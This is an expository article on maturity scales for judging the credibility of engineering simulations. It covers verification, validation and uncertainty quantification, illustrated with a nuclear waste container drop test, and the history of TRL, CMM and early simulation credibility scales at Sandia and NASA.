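# Maturity scales for grading the credibility of simulations

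## What the credibility of a simulation rests on

A maturity scale for simulations is a graded checklist on which engineers record how much evidence supports a computer calculation before anyone relies on it. The best known is the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM), which Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, published in 2007. NASA also has a scale, and engineers have begun to adapt such scales to models learned from data. A simulation here is a computer calculation of how a system behaves, usually made by solving equations from physics numerically. Its credibility is how far the available evidence justifies relying on it for a stated use. Most of that evidence comes from verification, validation and uncertainty quantification.

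### From a falling container to a prediction

Between 1986 and 2011 the German company WAK GmbH packed waste from experimental reactors at Karlsruhe into several thousand steel containers bound for a permanent repository, Konrad. The repository had no acceptance criteria until 2007, so WAK had to show that containers it had already filled would withstand an impact. It filled a current prototype with simulated waste and dropped it three times from 0.8 metres onto a concrete foundation faced with a steel plate 22 millimetres thick. Strain gauges recorded how much its metal stretched. WAK also commissioned the engineering firm Arup to simulate the drops. *Development, Analyses and Validation of Finite Element Model of FSC 2005* (Tso, Oldiges and colleagues, 2014) describes the work.

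The intended use of a simulation is the specific application and decision it is assessed for. Here, the intended use was to argue that the older containers were fit for disposal. Such a decision depends on a few outputs, called quantities of interest, such as the strain in a weld or a lid bolt.

Several models connect the real box to a number on a screen. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, distinguish conceptual, mathematical and computational models. The conceptual model sets out which objects and physical effects to include. Tso and colleagues treated the concrete foundation as perfectly rigid. The box contained 14 drums of lead blocks packed in sand. Nobody knew exactly where the blocks lay in each drum, so the engineers replaced the mixture with uniform sand, made dense enough to include the mass of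 the lead. They judged that the contents, enclosed in concrete inside the box, would affect the box's behaviour mainly through their weight. More computing cannot correct a wrong judgement in the conceptual model. In a list of engineering losses, Babuska (2006) includes the space shuttle Columbia, where the model used for the foam that struck the wing was based on the effect of small meteorites.

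The mathematical model turns the description into equations. The central equation for a solid body is Newton's second law, written for every small piece of material: ρa = ∇·σ + ρg, where ρ is the density, a the acceleration, σ the stress (internal force per unit area) and g gravity. The same equation holds for steel, sand and concrete, so each material also needs a rule that connects stress to deformation. The engineers used two straight lines for the steel of the box, one up to the point where the metal yields and a flatter one beyond it. For the concrete, they had measured the compressive strength and little else, and they let the software generate the remaining parameters from that value. The equations also need a starting state, which here includes the speed at which the box reaches the plate, about 4 metres per second after a fall of 0.8 metres.

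Nobody can solve these equations exactly for a welded box, so the computational model replaces the continuous structure with a mesh, in this case of 1.2 million small elements, and a commercial code, LS-Dyna, advances them through the impact in short time steps. This can introduce errors unrelated to the physics. The code may contain a bug, an engineer may enter the wrong plate thickness, or the mesh may be too coarse to follow a plate as it bends. Refining the mesh around even a single detail can slow the whole calculation, because smaller elements require shorter time steps. Fitting three elements across a 3-millimetre weld, for example, requires elements as small as 1 millimetre.

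The last link is the prediction. WAK planned to modify the model of the prototype to represent the older containers, and then draw conclusions about containers for which it had no drop tests.

### Verification

Code verification is checking that the software correctly implements the intended equations and algorithms. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, describes the usual procedure. The tester picks a problem with a known answer, solves it on a series of finer and finer meshes, and plots the error against the size of the mesh cells. Theory predicts how fast the error should shrink. For example, if the error should fall with the square of the cell size, halving the cell size should cut the error to a quarter. If the error only halves, the code probably contains a mistake. Exact answers to realistic equations are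 scarce, so testers often manufacture one. They choose a formula for the solution, substitute it into the equations, and feed the leftover terms into the code as an artificial load. Code verification also includes ordinary software practices, such as version control and rerunning old tests after every change.

A correct code can still give a poor answer on a coarse mesh. Solution verification estimates the numerical and human errors in one particular calculation, where the exact answer is unknown. The standard technique, Richardson extrapolation, uses the trend across meshes. If the error shrinks in proportion to hᵖ, where h is the cell size and p the order of the method, then two runs give an estimate of the exact value:

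φ(exact) ≈ φ(h/2) + [φ(h/2) − φ(h)] / (2ᵖ − 1)

ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2026) estimates the numerical error in a simple example, which predicts how far a ball flies when it is launched at 50 metres per second and slowed by air drag. The example solves the equations of motion with Euler's method, a crude scheme that moves forward in straight-line steps, and assumes that steps shorter than 0.05 seconds are impractical. Extrapolation puts the numerical error at about 2.78 metres in a predicted range of 86.61 metres. Tso and colleagues explain at length how they chose their mesh but report no comparable series of runs on finer meshes, so a reader cannot tell how much of their predicted strain is numerical error.

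Human error does not fit neatly into this scheme. Oberkampf and colleagues put it under solution verification because a large analysis may involve tens of geometry files, hundreds of materials and thousands of welds or fasteners, and even careful people make mistakes at that scale. Their remedies are simple, chiefly having someone else check the inputs and outputs or repeat the run. Such mistakes can have serious consequences. Babuska's list includes the Mars Climate Orbiter, which was lost because English and metric units were mixed, and the Sleipner offshore platform, which sank in 1991 after an inaccurate structural calculation.

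### Validation and the tests behind it

Validation measures how well a model represents the real world for its intended use, normally by comparison with experiments, whereas verification involves no comparison with the real system. *Model Verification and Validation Methods*, a teaching text by the University of Alabama in Huntsville, borrows two questions to explain the difference: is the model "coded right" (verification), and is the right model coded (validation)?

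Tso and colleagues validated the container model by plotting the calculated strain histories over those from the gauges. They found good agreement at many gauges in all three drops. In the third drop, the calculations disagreed with some gauges on the lower half of the box. The engineers attributed this to the first two impacts, which they said had cracked the concrete inside and loosened it from the steel. They reran the model with bounding assumptions about this damage and concluded that it accounted for the mismatch. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after finding the disagreement. The published evidence of agreement is also limited to a selection of curves that readers must compare by eye, without a value for the typical or worst error. Oberkampf and colleagues instead want a validation metric, a computed difference between simulation and experiment that includes the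 uncertainty of both.

Solution verification should come before the model is compared with measurements. In the example of the ball, ten launches gave an average range of 80.26 metres, so the model overshot by 6.35 metres. Up to 2.78 metres of that gap might come from Euler's method rather than the physics of drag. An analyst who skipped solution verification might adjust the drag coefficient to close the gap, and would then carry a wrong coefficient into the next prediction.

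Experiments also differ in how much they test at once. A separate effects test isolates a single effect or component, as when WAK's contractors crushed a cylinder of the container's concrete to find its strength. An integral effects test, such as the drops, tests the whole assembly with all its parts interacting. Integral tests resemble the intended use more closely but are harder to interpret, because errors in two parts of the model can cancel. Given two models that fit the data equally well, Oberkampf and colleagues credit more predictive capability to the one tuned on separate effects tests than to the one that had to be tuned on the whole assembly. If a model reproduces the drop only after its makers adjust it to match that drop, the match is little evidence that it can predict how the next container will behave.

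### Two kinds of not knowing

Uncertainty quantification means identifying the sources of uncertainty and calculating their effect on the result. In its simplest form, the analyst assigns a range of values to each uncertain input, draws thousands of random combinations, runs the simulation for each and measures the spread of the results. ASME simulated the ball's flight 10,000 times with varying air density, launch speed, launch angle and drag coefficient, and got a standard deviation of 5.89 metres in the ball's range. A sensitivity analysis, which compares how much each input contributes to the spread, showed that the drag coefficient contributed most.

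The figure of 5.89 metres combines two kinds of uncertainty. Air density varies from one launch to the next. Such natural variation is aleatory uncertainty, which more study can describe better but not reduce. The drag coefficient of a given ball has a definite value, but the analyst knows it only to within 10 per cent. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which a good measurement would reduce. Uncertainty about the same quantity can be of either kind, depending on the question. In WAK's test box, uncertainty about the positions of the lead blocks was epistemic, because the blocks had definite positions that nobody had recorded. Across thousands of containers, the arrangement of the waste varies, so the uncertainty is aleatory.

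Risk analysts separate aleatory uncertainty (random variation) from epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge) because they call for different responses. If a simulation gives a one in twenty chance that a weld tears, a manager will want to know whether one container in twenty would fail or whether the engineers are unsure about a property that all the containers share. A few failures are to be expected in the first case, while in the second there may be none or thousands. Uncertainty about the form of the model is the hardest epistemic uncertainty to quantify. Analysts sometimes estimate it by running a rival model of the same process, when they have one and the resources to run it.

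### Deciding what to check

No project can examine every effect with equal care, so experts draw up a Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT), which lists the physical effects that matter in a simulation and how well each is modelled. *UQ's Role in Modeling and Simulation Planning, Credibility and Assessment*, by Rider, Witkowski and Mousseau, shows one from a Sandia project on the fracture of metal, in which a punch strikes a clamped plate. The experts graded each effect high (H), medium (M) or low (L), first for the consequence of getting it wrong, which they called importance, and then for the state of the equations, the code and the validation.

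| Physical effect | Importance | Equations | Code | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ductile failure of the material | H | M | M | L |
| Large permanent deformation of metals | H | H | M | M |
| Loads from inertia | H | H | H | M |
| Contact between parts | H | H | M | M |
| Friction between punch and plate | M | M | M | L |
| Plate held fast in its clamp (boundary conditions) | L | H | H | L |

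An effect of high importance needs a high grade. A medium grade is marginal, and a low one is a gap that the project must address. Any grade is acceptable for an effect of low importance. Using the table, the team therefore focused on ductile failure, which was highly important and had hardly any validation.

In the row on boundary conditions, the experts first rated the model's assumption that the plate could not slip in its clamp as highly important and poorly validated. Experimenters then inspected the rig and decided that the plate was not slipping, so the team lowered the importance to L, which cleared the warning. One could object that the team should have changed the validation grade instead, because the inspection was evidence for the assumption and a slipping plate would have mattered just as much as before. The choice made no difference to the outcome of the project, but a later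 user with a different clamp would interpret the two versions of the table quite differently.

WAK's engineers made the same sort of ranking informally when they decided the position of the lead blocks was secondary. The PIRT makes such judgements explicit, so another expert can dispute them.

### Why good physics and good people were not enough

WAK could drop a box, but a full test is not always possible. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and its weapons laboratories have since had to support the yearly certification of the stockpile without that final check. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) lists other events that nobody can stage in full, including the catastrophic failure of a reactor's containment building and a transport accident involving a nuclear weapon.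 A nuclear waste repository has to contain the waste for thousands of years, far longer than any experiment can run. In all these cases, much of the argument for safety depends on the simulation, supported by tests of parts, and somebody outside the team has to be able to judge that simulation.

Oberkampf and colleagues at Sandia "flatly reject" some engineers' view that the simulation with the most detailed physics must predict best. More detail doesn't fix a bug or a mesh that is too coarse. In their view, the large risk studies of reactors and waste repositories had shown that software quality, numerical error, validation and uncertainty all affect the result. A more detailed model also tends to need more inputs, which somebody has to measure or guess.

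The other answer was to trust the analyst. Outstanding scientists are valuable, but one person cannot vouch for every part of an analysis involving hundreds of materials and several teams. Software engineers had already learned that large projects depend on planning and managing the process. Oberkampf and colleagues base their case against both answers on long experience and offer no controlled comparison of projects that did and did not follow their advice. Their argument about scale is still hard to reject, because a reviewer can learn far more from a record of tests than from an analyst's reputation.

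### Process, accuracy and adequacy

A maturity grade describes how complete and rigorous the work behind a simulation is. Accuracy is how close the simulation's results come to reality, and adequacy is whether it is good enough for its intended use. In ASME's ball example, the model went through solution verification, uncertainty quantification and validation, but still overshot by 6.35 metres. A careless analyst might have predicted the correct distance, 80 metres, by luck. The user in the example needs a prediction good to within 7 metres. The model fails because numerical error, input uncertainty and scatter in the tests, combined and added to the overshoot, give about 13.1 metres. It would have passed if the user had needed a prediction good only to within 15 metres.

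The term "validation" has sometimes covered both assessing a model's accuracy and judging whether that accuracy is adequate. The US Department of Defense has called a model "validated" when its makers have compared it with some reference, it has a defined domain of use, and it meets the accuracy requirement there. Oberkampf and colleagues found that this combined meaning misled the people who received the results. They limited validation to assessing accuracy and left adequacy out of their maturity assessment. They argue that whether an error is tolerable depends on the budget, the schedule, the consequences of failure and the decision maker's willingness to take risks, all of which can change while the simulation stays the same.

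## Technology readiness levels and software maturity models, 1970s to 2006

Managers were grading computing departments, new technologies and software suppliers by stages long before engineers graded simulations that way. In 1973 Richard Nolan studied the computing budgets of three firms, saw that spending rose along an S-shaped curve, and derived four stages of growth from its bends: initiation, contagion, control and integration. Nolan and others later extended the scheme to six stages and added advice on managing them, and textbooks adopted it. El Emam and Goldenson (1999), in *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments*, cite a survey of studies of the scheme, which found most of its testable hypotheses unconfirmed. The expected signs of maturity at each stage did not reliably advance together, and some moved in opposite directions. A single stage number describes a department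 poorly when it can be far ahead in planning and far behind in cost control.

Two later scales more directly influenced the model Sandia published in 2007. NASA's technology readiness levels grade a product, while the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) grades the organisation that writes software. Both now have versions for machine learning.

### Technology readiness levels

NASA pioneered technology readiness levels in the late 1980s to lower the risk of acquiring advanced systems by giving everyone involved the same way to judge a technology's maturity. The US Department of Defense adopted the scale, and Oberkampf and colleagues reproduce the department's description of the nine levels, summarized below.

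| Level | What developers have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | Basic scientific principles |
| 2 | An idea for an application, still on paper |
| 3 | Analysis and laboratory work that supports the critical functions, part by part |
| 4 | Basic components working together in a laboratory |
| 5 | Components working together in a realistic simulated environment |
| 6 | A representative prototype working in a relevant environment |
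| 7 | A prototype working in actual operating conditions |
| 8 | The finished system passing its tests |
| 9 | The finished system succeeding in real missions |

Each level is based on an identifiable demonstration. Higher levels require hardware closer to the finished product and test conditions closer to real service, so a grade applies to a product in a particular environment. WAK's drop tests, for instance, would count as roughly level 6. The scale helps a buyer distinguish a promising laboratory result from equipment that has worked in the field, but it covers only what developers have already shown and does not estimate the money or time that the next step will take.

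The simulation of those drops has no obvious place on the scale. LS-Dyna is a commercial code and would score near the top as a product, but the engineers' model of the container was new, and WAK needed to know whether the strains it predicted were right. Judging that requires examining the mesh, the material data and the comparison with the gauges, none of which appears in the nine levels.

Software in general fits the levels poorly. Oberkampf and colleagues describe a study in which Smith concluded that the levels would need significant changes to be useful for ready-made software, whether commercial, government-owned or open-source. One difficulty is that the scale follows a product from idea to first use, so two finished packages can both be at level 9 but differ greatly in quality. Clay and colleagues tried to adapt the levels to simulation codes and reached the same conclusion. They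 found that any adaptation would have to include the aspects of predictive capability that Sandia's model later graded.

### Five levels for software organisations

The Capability Maturity Model (CMM) began as a way for the US Department of Defense to assess software contractors. The department increasingly depended on software that had not been written when it signed the contract, so it had to judge the supplier instead of testing the product. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University sponsored by the department, began work on the model in 1987. Watts Humphrey set out its five levels, drawing on his earlier experience at IBM.

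| Level | How the organisation works | Process areas that define the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Initial | Results depend on "competent people and heroics" | None |
| 2 Repeatable | Managers plan and track each project | Requirements, planning, tracking, subcontractors, quality assurance, configuration management |
| 3 Defined | Projects follow a standard process | Training, peer reviews, coordination between groups, product engineering and others |
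| 4 Managed | Managers measure the process and the product | Quantitative process management, software quality management |
| 5 Optimizing | The organisation keeps improving its process | Defect prevention, management of changes in technology and process |

The model is staged, which means that each process area belongs to one level and an organisation has to satisfy the lower levels before it can claim a higher one. A company with excellent peer reviews but no proper project planning stays at level 1. El Emam and Birk (1999), in *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measures of Software Development Process Capability*, explain that the model's designers fixed this order because they believed that successful organisations had historically improved in this sequence and that the early practices gave the later ones a stable base. The second reason makes sense, since statistics on how long testing takes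 mean little if every project tests in its own way. The historical claim is less certain. El Emam and Goldenson, who are sympathetic to the model, wrote in 1999 that researchers still had to clarify whether successful organisations had improved in that order.

The designers also predicted that as an organisation climbs the maturity levels, its projects will finish closer to their targets, the results will scatter less around those targets, and the targets will become more ambitious. As far as El Emam and Goldenson knew in 1999, nobody had tested the prediction about scatter.

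The CMM inspired many other maturity models, including ones for testing, maintenance and the management of people. Industry, government and the Software Engineering Institute then worked together to combine several of them into the CMM's successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI). The international standard ISO/IEC 15504, in preparation during the 1990s, instead grades each process separately from level 0 to level 5, so a company might have level 3 for design, level 1 for testing and no overall level. The later simulation scale from Sandia also grades its elements separately.

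An appraisal under any of these models starts with a sponsor, who sets its purpose and scope. A team, of five to nine people in some methods, selects a sample of projects, inspects documents and interviews staff. Early CMM evaluations also used a questionnaire, with questions such as whether projects follow a written policy for planning their work. The team compares this evidence, which is mostly documents and testimony, with the practices in the model and uses its judgement to agree on ratings. It may then discuss the ratings with the interviewees before reporting to the organisation.

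### Levels as a condition of business

Organisations used appraisals to find their own weaknesses, and buyers used them to choose suppliers. Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues (1996), in *Empirical Studies of Software Process Assessment Methods*, report that the US Navy and Air Force used scores to help decide who won contracts, and that software organisations came under pressure to reach a set level, such as level 3. Private buyers also began to ask for suppliers' ratings, according to *From Anarchy to Optimizing*, and some suppliers improved their processes to show that they were serious about quality. By the late 1990s companies had carried out probably thousands of CMM assessments and spent billions of dollars on improvements based on the model.

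Using one score for both purposes creates a conflict. A company that wants to improve benefits from admitting its weaknesses, but a supplier that needs level 3 to win a bid has a reason to hide them. El Emam and Goldenson point out that people who have been through one assessment may know the "right" answers at the next. They raise this as an obstacle to measuring repeatability, but it applies equally to a contractor facing a second evaluation. Their review concentrates on assessments that organisations undertook to improve themselves, where scores are probably most trustworthy because no contract is at stake.

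### The early critics

In 1991 Bollinger and McGowan criticised the Software Engineering Institute's method of scoring suppliers, which they thought made the results less reliable. In 1992 Card complained that different teams had reached inconsistent results for the same organisation. Others objected that nobody had shown that the levels mattered. Hersh, who firmly believed that moving up the scale brought substantial returns, conceded in 1993 that "we still can't prove it". Jones argued that the institute had released the model without seriously testing the idea. As late as 1998 Gray and Smith dismissed the whole approach as a set of untested assertions.

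Humphrey and Curtis replied to Bollinger and McGowan in the same year. They reported a Cronbach alpha of 0.9 for the level 2 and 3 questions but gave no details of the study. Alpha runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the answers to different questions rise and fall together across organisations. A value of 0.9 is high, but it does not answer the objection. If an assessor's general impression of a company influences every answer, alpha will be high even when the next assessor forms the opposite impression.

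A better answer to Card's complaint was that the conflicting teams had often examined different parts of the organisation, or at least interviewed different people, so nobody should have expected identical scores. That excuses the assessors but does little to help a buyer, who sees one score and cannot know which interviews would have changed it.

Herbsleb responded to the lack of evidence by arguing that management consists of placing good bets and that waiting for conclusive results can be a serious mistake. El Emam and Goldenson added that Gray and Smith had offered no evidence for their own claims either. This is true, but the burden of proof lay with those who wanted suppliers to reach a maturity level. By then El Emam, Goldenson and others had begun to collect the data.

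### Whether assessors agree

The best data on agreement between assessors come from the trials of ISO/IEC 15504, known by the project name SPICE. Assessors using the standard rate attributes of a process, such as how well it is planned and managed, as not, partially, largely or fully achieved. To measure agreement, the organisers split an assessment team into two groups that attended the same interviews and inspected the same documents. The groups rated the process without conferring, then met to settle on a final rating.

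Simply counting how often the groups agree would flatter them. If both groups answer "largely achieved" most of the time, they will often coincide even when they choose at random. The researchers therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of ratings on which the groups agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each group assigned its ratings at random, in the proportions it actually used. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

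El Emam and Goldenson work through an invented example in which two groups agree on 38.4 per cent of ratings. One group rates 25.6 per cent of the attributes "fully achieved" and the other 5.1 per cent, so they would agree on that rating by chance 1.3 per cent of the time (0.256 × 0.051). Adding up the chance agreement for all four ratings gives 27.3 per cent. Kappa is then (0.384 − 0.273) / (1 − 0.273), or only 0.15.

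Real assessors did much better. In two early SPICE studies, Goldenson and colleagues report 77 per cent agreement on the design process of one organisation and 78 per cent on quality management in another. The kappas, 0.59 and 0.70, differ more than the percentages because the expected chance agreement, calculated from these figures, was about 44 per cent in the first organisation and 27 per cent in the second.

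As results accumulated, El Emam and Goldenson reported how kappa varied across many assessed processes. A quarter of the processes had a kappa of 0.44 or less, half had 0.62 or less, and the top quarter exceeded 0.78. They judged most of the assessments respectable by comparing these values with a benchmark for doctors' diagnoses, which counts values below 0.40 as poor and above 0.75 as excellent.

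That is a fair verdict on the ratings. This form of kappa even understates agreement a little, because it counts "largely" against "fully" as just as complete a disagreement as "not" against "fully". But the trials left out a large part of the problem, because both groups heard the same interviews. A second team might have asked different questions, met different people or picked different projects, and defenders of the CMM had blamed those differences for Card's inconsistent results. El Emam and Goldenson acknowledge that the figures describe the reliability of ratings, not of whole assessments. Two fully independent appraisals would presumably agree less.

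In a study during a training course, inexperienced assessors also gave quite different ratings from experienced ones. At a SPICE meeting, 26 people, many of them seasoned assessors, ranked the influences on reliability. Twenty-four rated the lead assessor's competence as highly influential, but only three said the same of whether assessors came from inside or outside the organisation, even though some of the agreement studies had found that one of these groups rated systematically higher than the other. The rating method also affected agreement. Assessors agreed better about low capability levels when they saw all the evidence before rating.

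Unreliable scores do the most harm when a contract depends on them. A supplier just above level 3 in one appraisal might fall just below it in another. Goldenson and colleagues warn that a company may lose to a rival whose higher score results from measurement error. They conclude that assessments can "inform our best judgment, not replace it".

### Whether higher scores go with better results

A score can be perfectly repeatable but worthless. El Emam and Goldenson give the example of measuring children's intelligence by how far they can throw a stone. For process scores, the test is whether organisations that score well go on to produce better software, or produce it on time and within budget.

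Companies published impressive gains. *From Anarchy to Optimizing* cites Hughes Aircraft, which reported that a one-time investment of $400,000 in a staff of 500 was saving $2 million a year. Carnegie Mellon University (2004) collected examples, including a Raytheon group that improved its average cost performance by 5 per cent as it moved from CMM level 4 to CMMI level 5. Such cases show that improvement is possible, but not how common it is, because companies that gained nothing rarely report it and those at low levels seldom keep the records that would reveal it.

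Goldenson and Herbsleb surveyed 138 people from 56 organisations in the United States and Canada, one to three years after a CMM assessment. At level 3, 80 per cent rated their organisation's ability to meet schedules as good or excellent, compared with 39 per cent at level 1. For staff morale, the figures were 60 and 23 per cent. Developers and the managers responsible for process improvement showed no consistent difference in their answers, so enthusiasm for the programme is unlikely to explain these ratings. But all the respondents were judging their own organisations, and many must have known how they had scored in the assessment.

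Lawlis and colleagues used records of US Air Force contracts. Among projects at levels 1 to 3, those at higher levels generally came closer to their planned cost and schedule. These records are better evidence than opinion, although a project can also meet its targets because they were generous.

El Emam and Birk examined individual projects, using data from the second phase of the SPICE trials, which covered 70 assessments in 44 organisations between 1996 and 1998. They scored each attribute from 1 ("not achieved") to 4 ("fully achieved") and added up the scores for the five attributes in the first three levels. They left out levels 4 and 5, which an earlier analysis had found to measure something separate and which at least half the projects did not practise at all. The assessment's sponsor, or someone the sponsor chose, graded each project's performance from poor to excellent. El Emam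 and Birk then calculated the correlation between score and performance, separately for organisations with up to 50 IT staff ("small") and for larger ones. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect linear relationship in which both rise together.

| Performance measure | Design, small | Design, large | Coding, small | Coding, large | Testing, small | Testing, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
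| Meeting the budget | 0.06 | **0.48** | −0.12 | **0.88** | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| Meeting the schedule | **0.45** | **0.68** | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.16 |
| Customer satisfaction | 0.04 | **0.47** | −0.23 | 0.33 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Satisfying requirements | 0.22 | **0.52** | −0.23 | 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Productivity | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.16 | −0.18 | **0.50** |
| Staff morale | 0.12 | **0.55** | −0.06 | 0.52 | −0.18 | −0.20 |
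| *Number of projects* | 18 | 27 | 18 | 14 | 18 | 18 |

Bold marks correlations of at least 0.3 that were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the larger organisations, a better-rated design process correlated with better performance on five of the six measures. In the small ones, the only such correlation was between design and meeting the schedule. El Emam and Birk suggest that the standard's measures may not suit small organisations, or that process matters less to them. The second explanation is plausible because a team of five can settle things in conversation that a department of 200 has to write down.

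The samples are small, and the correlation of 0.88 between coding and budget, from only 14 projects, is implausibly high for one influence among many. The sponsors may also have known the scores when they graded the projects. The analysis does not adjust for staff skill or the difficulty of the work, and a company that can afford a well-run design process may also hire better engineers. El Emam and Birk warn that unfavourable studies may never be published, given the "large vested interests" in process assessment.

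Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, used defect records rather than opinions to study 30 software products from one large IT firm. Higher CMM levels were associated with higher quality and, apart from the effect of that quality, with more development effort. The better quality saved so much rework that effort and development time fell overall. *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), an earlier version of the work, estimated that a 1 per cent improvement in quality, measured by the scarcity of defects, cut development time by 0.45 per cent and effort by 0.61 per cent, after allowing for product size and the vagueness of requirements. These percentages measure the effect of better quality, not how much a higher CMM level improves quality. Quality at the firm did rise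 with each round of process improvement, but by less each time.

Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011), in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, followed the development of an inventory system over twenty years, while the firm that wrote it rose from CMM level 1 to level 5. Using records of 7,545 defects, they estimated how likely each was to be severe, allowing for the software's size, complexity and ambiguity. Of the defects caught during development, 58 per cent were severe, and each additional level lowered that probability by about 2.7 percentage points. Of those that surfaced in use, 61 per cent were severe, and the effect was much larger, which works out at roughly 14 points per level for an average product. Mature processes reduced severity most in large or complex software and least where the requirements were unclear.

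Studying one firm removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between companies, but it makes time another confounder. As the firm's level rose, its staff also came to know the system and probably acquired better tools. The firm dropped from level 3 to level 2 in the thirteenth year before recovering, which slightly weakens the correlation between level and time. The 2000 and 2011 papers also describe rather similar settings, so they may not be independent evidence.

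Other results were less favourable. McGarry and colleagues compared 15 projects within one company and found no strong link between scores and performance, though all the relationships were in the expected direction. Hewlett-Packard's own improvement programme cut the density of defects by a factor of six in nine years, but reduced critical and serious defects by a factor of only 2.5.

Together, the studies make it likely that disciplined software work is associated with better results, at least in larger organisations. They give much less support for using maturity levels in contracts, because a supplier that raises its score to qualify may change its paperwork more than its practice.

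### From organisations to simulations

A more basic limitation for anyone relying on a simulation is that a CMM or CMMI level describes how an organisation usually works rather than how well it did a particular calculation. A company at level 5 can still run a calculation on too coarse a mesh, or use a model of concrete that nobody has compared with a test.

CMMI for Development, version 1.2 (2006), includes areas named verification and validation, but it uses the terms as software engineers do, with different meanings from those used in simulation. Verification ensures that selected work products meet their specified requirements, and validation demonstrates that a product fulfils its intended use in its intended environment. Arup could have met the verification requirement by delivering a container model that matched the contract's specification, without estimating the numerical error in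 any of the strains. Oberkampf and colleagues found these definitions "of little utility" for simulation, and the engineering societies had already written their own.

The Sandia team tried to use the existing schemes, including some that other groups had designed for simulations. Its main complaint was that the grades were hard to interpret. It was often unclear whether a grade described the quality of the process or of the results.

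## The first scales made for simulations, 2003 to 2009

People who worked on American military models and nuclear weapons wrote the first scales specifically for simulations. NASA followed after it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. These designers all wanted to grade the evidence behind a simulation, but they disagreed over whether a high grade should mean that the analysts had worked thoroughly or that the result was good enough to act on.

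### A ladder, two meters and a table

Scott Harmon, a consultant, and Simone Youngblood of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory wrote a scale for the validation process. They argued that validation produces only information about the model, and that this information should be correct, complete and worthy of confidence. As Oberkampf and colleagues summarize the scheme, an assessor grades five ingredients of validation: the conceptual model, the results of verification, the reference data, the criteria for acceptance and the results of the simulation. The assessor places each at one of six levels. At the lowest level, nobody knows how mature the work is, and at the second the only support is "It works, trust me." The next three levels require, in turn, that the simulation represent the right objects and properties, represent them completely enough, and be accurate enough. At the top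 level, the assessor is confident that the simulation is valid.

The lower levels usefully separate a developer's assurance from evidence. The upper levels depend on the word "enough", which has no meaning until someone says what the simulation is for. Harmon and Youngblood also took the US Department of Defense's broad view of validation, which accepts another code or an expert's opinion as reference data, whereas the engineering societies accept only experiments. Two simulations could therefore reach the same level with very different support.

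Logan and Nitta, who worked on the reliability and safety of nuclear weapons, proposed two "meters", one for verification and one for validation. On the verification meter, the code first has a name, then a new name, and then a user's manual. At higher steps, developers put the code under version control, run it on a suite of test problems and verify 90 per cent of each kind of model in it. At the top step, they have verified everything. On the validation meter, the code first completes one time step and then a whole run, and the step after that is "blind trust in the result". The remaining steps are calibration against experiments, a solution on a fine enough mesh, validated components, a validated system and, at the top, negligible uncertainty.

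The lowest steps are presumably a joke, but the order of the higher ones is a problem, because a single line of steps works only if every project advances in that order. The meter can't sensibly grade a project like WAK's, which has tests of the whole container (a step near the top) but no published mesh study (a step in the middle).

Martin Pilch of Sandia and colleagues avoided this problem by using a table. Its nine rows cover the life of a weapons calculation, from the request for service through planning, review, solution verification and uncertainty quantification to acceptance and archiving. Its four columns are increasing levels of formality, and each cell lists what the team should achieve. The table can show that a project is ahead in one row and behind in another. Pilch and colleagues defined the columns by the work that the simulation supports: research, weapon design, partial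 support for approving a component, and approval that relies heavily on the simulation. A team can therefore also use the table to see how much formality its task needs.

### NASA's trial scales

In January 2004, a NASA team drawing agency-wide lessons from the Columbia accident asked for a standard on developing, documenting and operating simulations, without mentioning a scale. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Babula, Bertch and colleagues, reports that the agency's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, added a scale to the request in 2006, for decisions that affect human safety or mission success. In the interim standard of December 2006, NASA explained that decision makers often misjudge the risk they are taking because nobody has properly assessed the uncertainties in a simulation.

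The interim standard offered two scales. One had seven elements: code verification, solution verification, validation, predictive capability, technical review, process control and the qualifications of the people involved. The other had fifteen elements in three groups, which covered whether the simulation fit its intended use, whether its developers built it well and whether analysts used it correctly. Both scales had the same four levels: research, development, production and rigorous. At the research level, a team had established credibility only for the basics of the model. From the production level up, the team had to test the simulation for the specific application.

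Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center wrote the seven-element scale and then refined it. Blattnig, Green and colleagues explain their choices in *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*. They kept the number of categories small because psychologists have found that people can handle only five to nine distinct judgements at a time. They included only categories where a failure would undermine the result however good everything else was. They used an even number of levels so that an undecided assessor could not settle for the middle one. A category gets the highest level whose conditions it meets in full.

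They tried the scale on a statistical study that used records going back to 1851 to predict the position and strength of hurricanes up to five days ahead. They also tried it on an analysis of radiation inside a spacecraft, meant to help decide whether a mission to the Moon or Mars needs extra shielding. For the radiation analysis, they set only the levels it would have to reach.

| Category | Hurricanes, required | Hurricanes, achieved | Radiation, required |
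|---|---|---|---|
| Code verification | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Solution verification | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Validation | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Prediction uncertainty | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Technical review | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Process control | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Qualifications | 1 | 3 | 2 |

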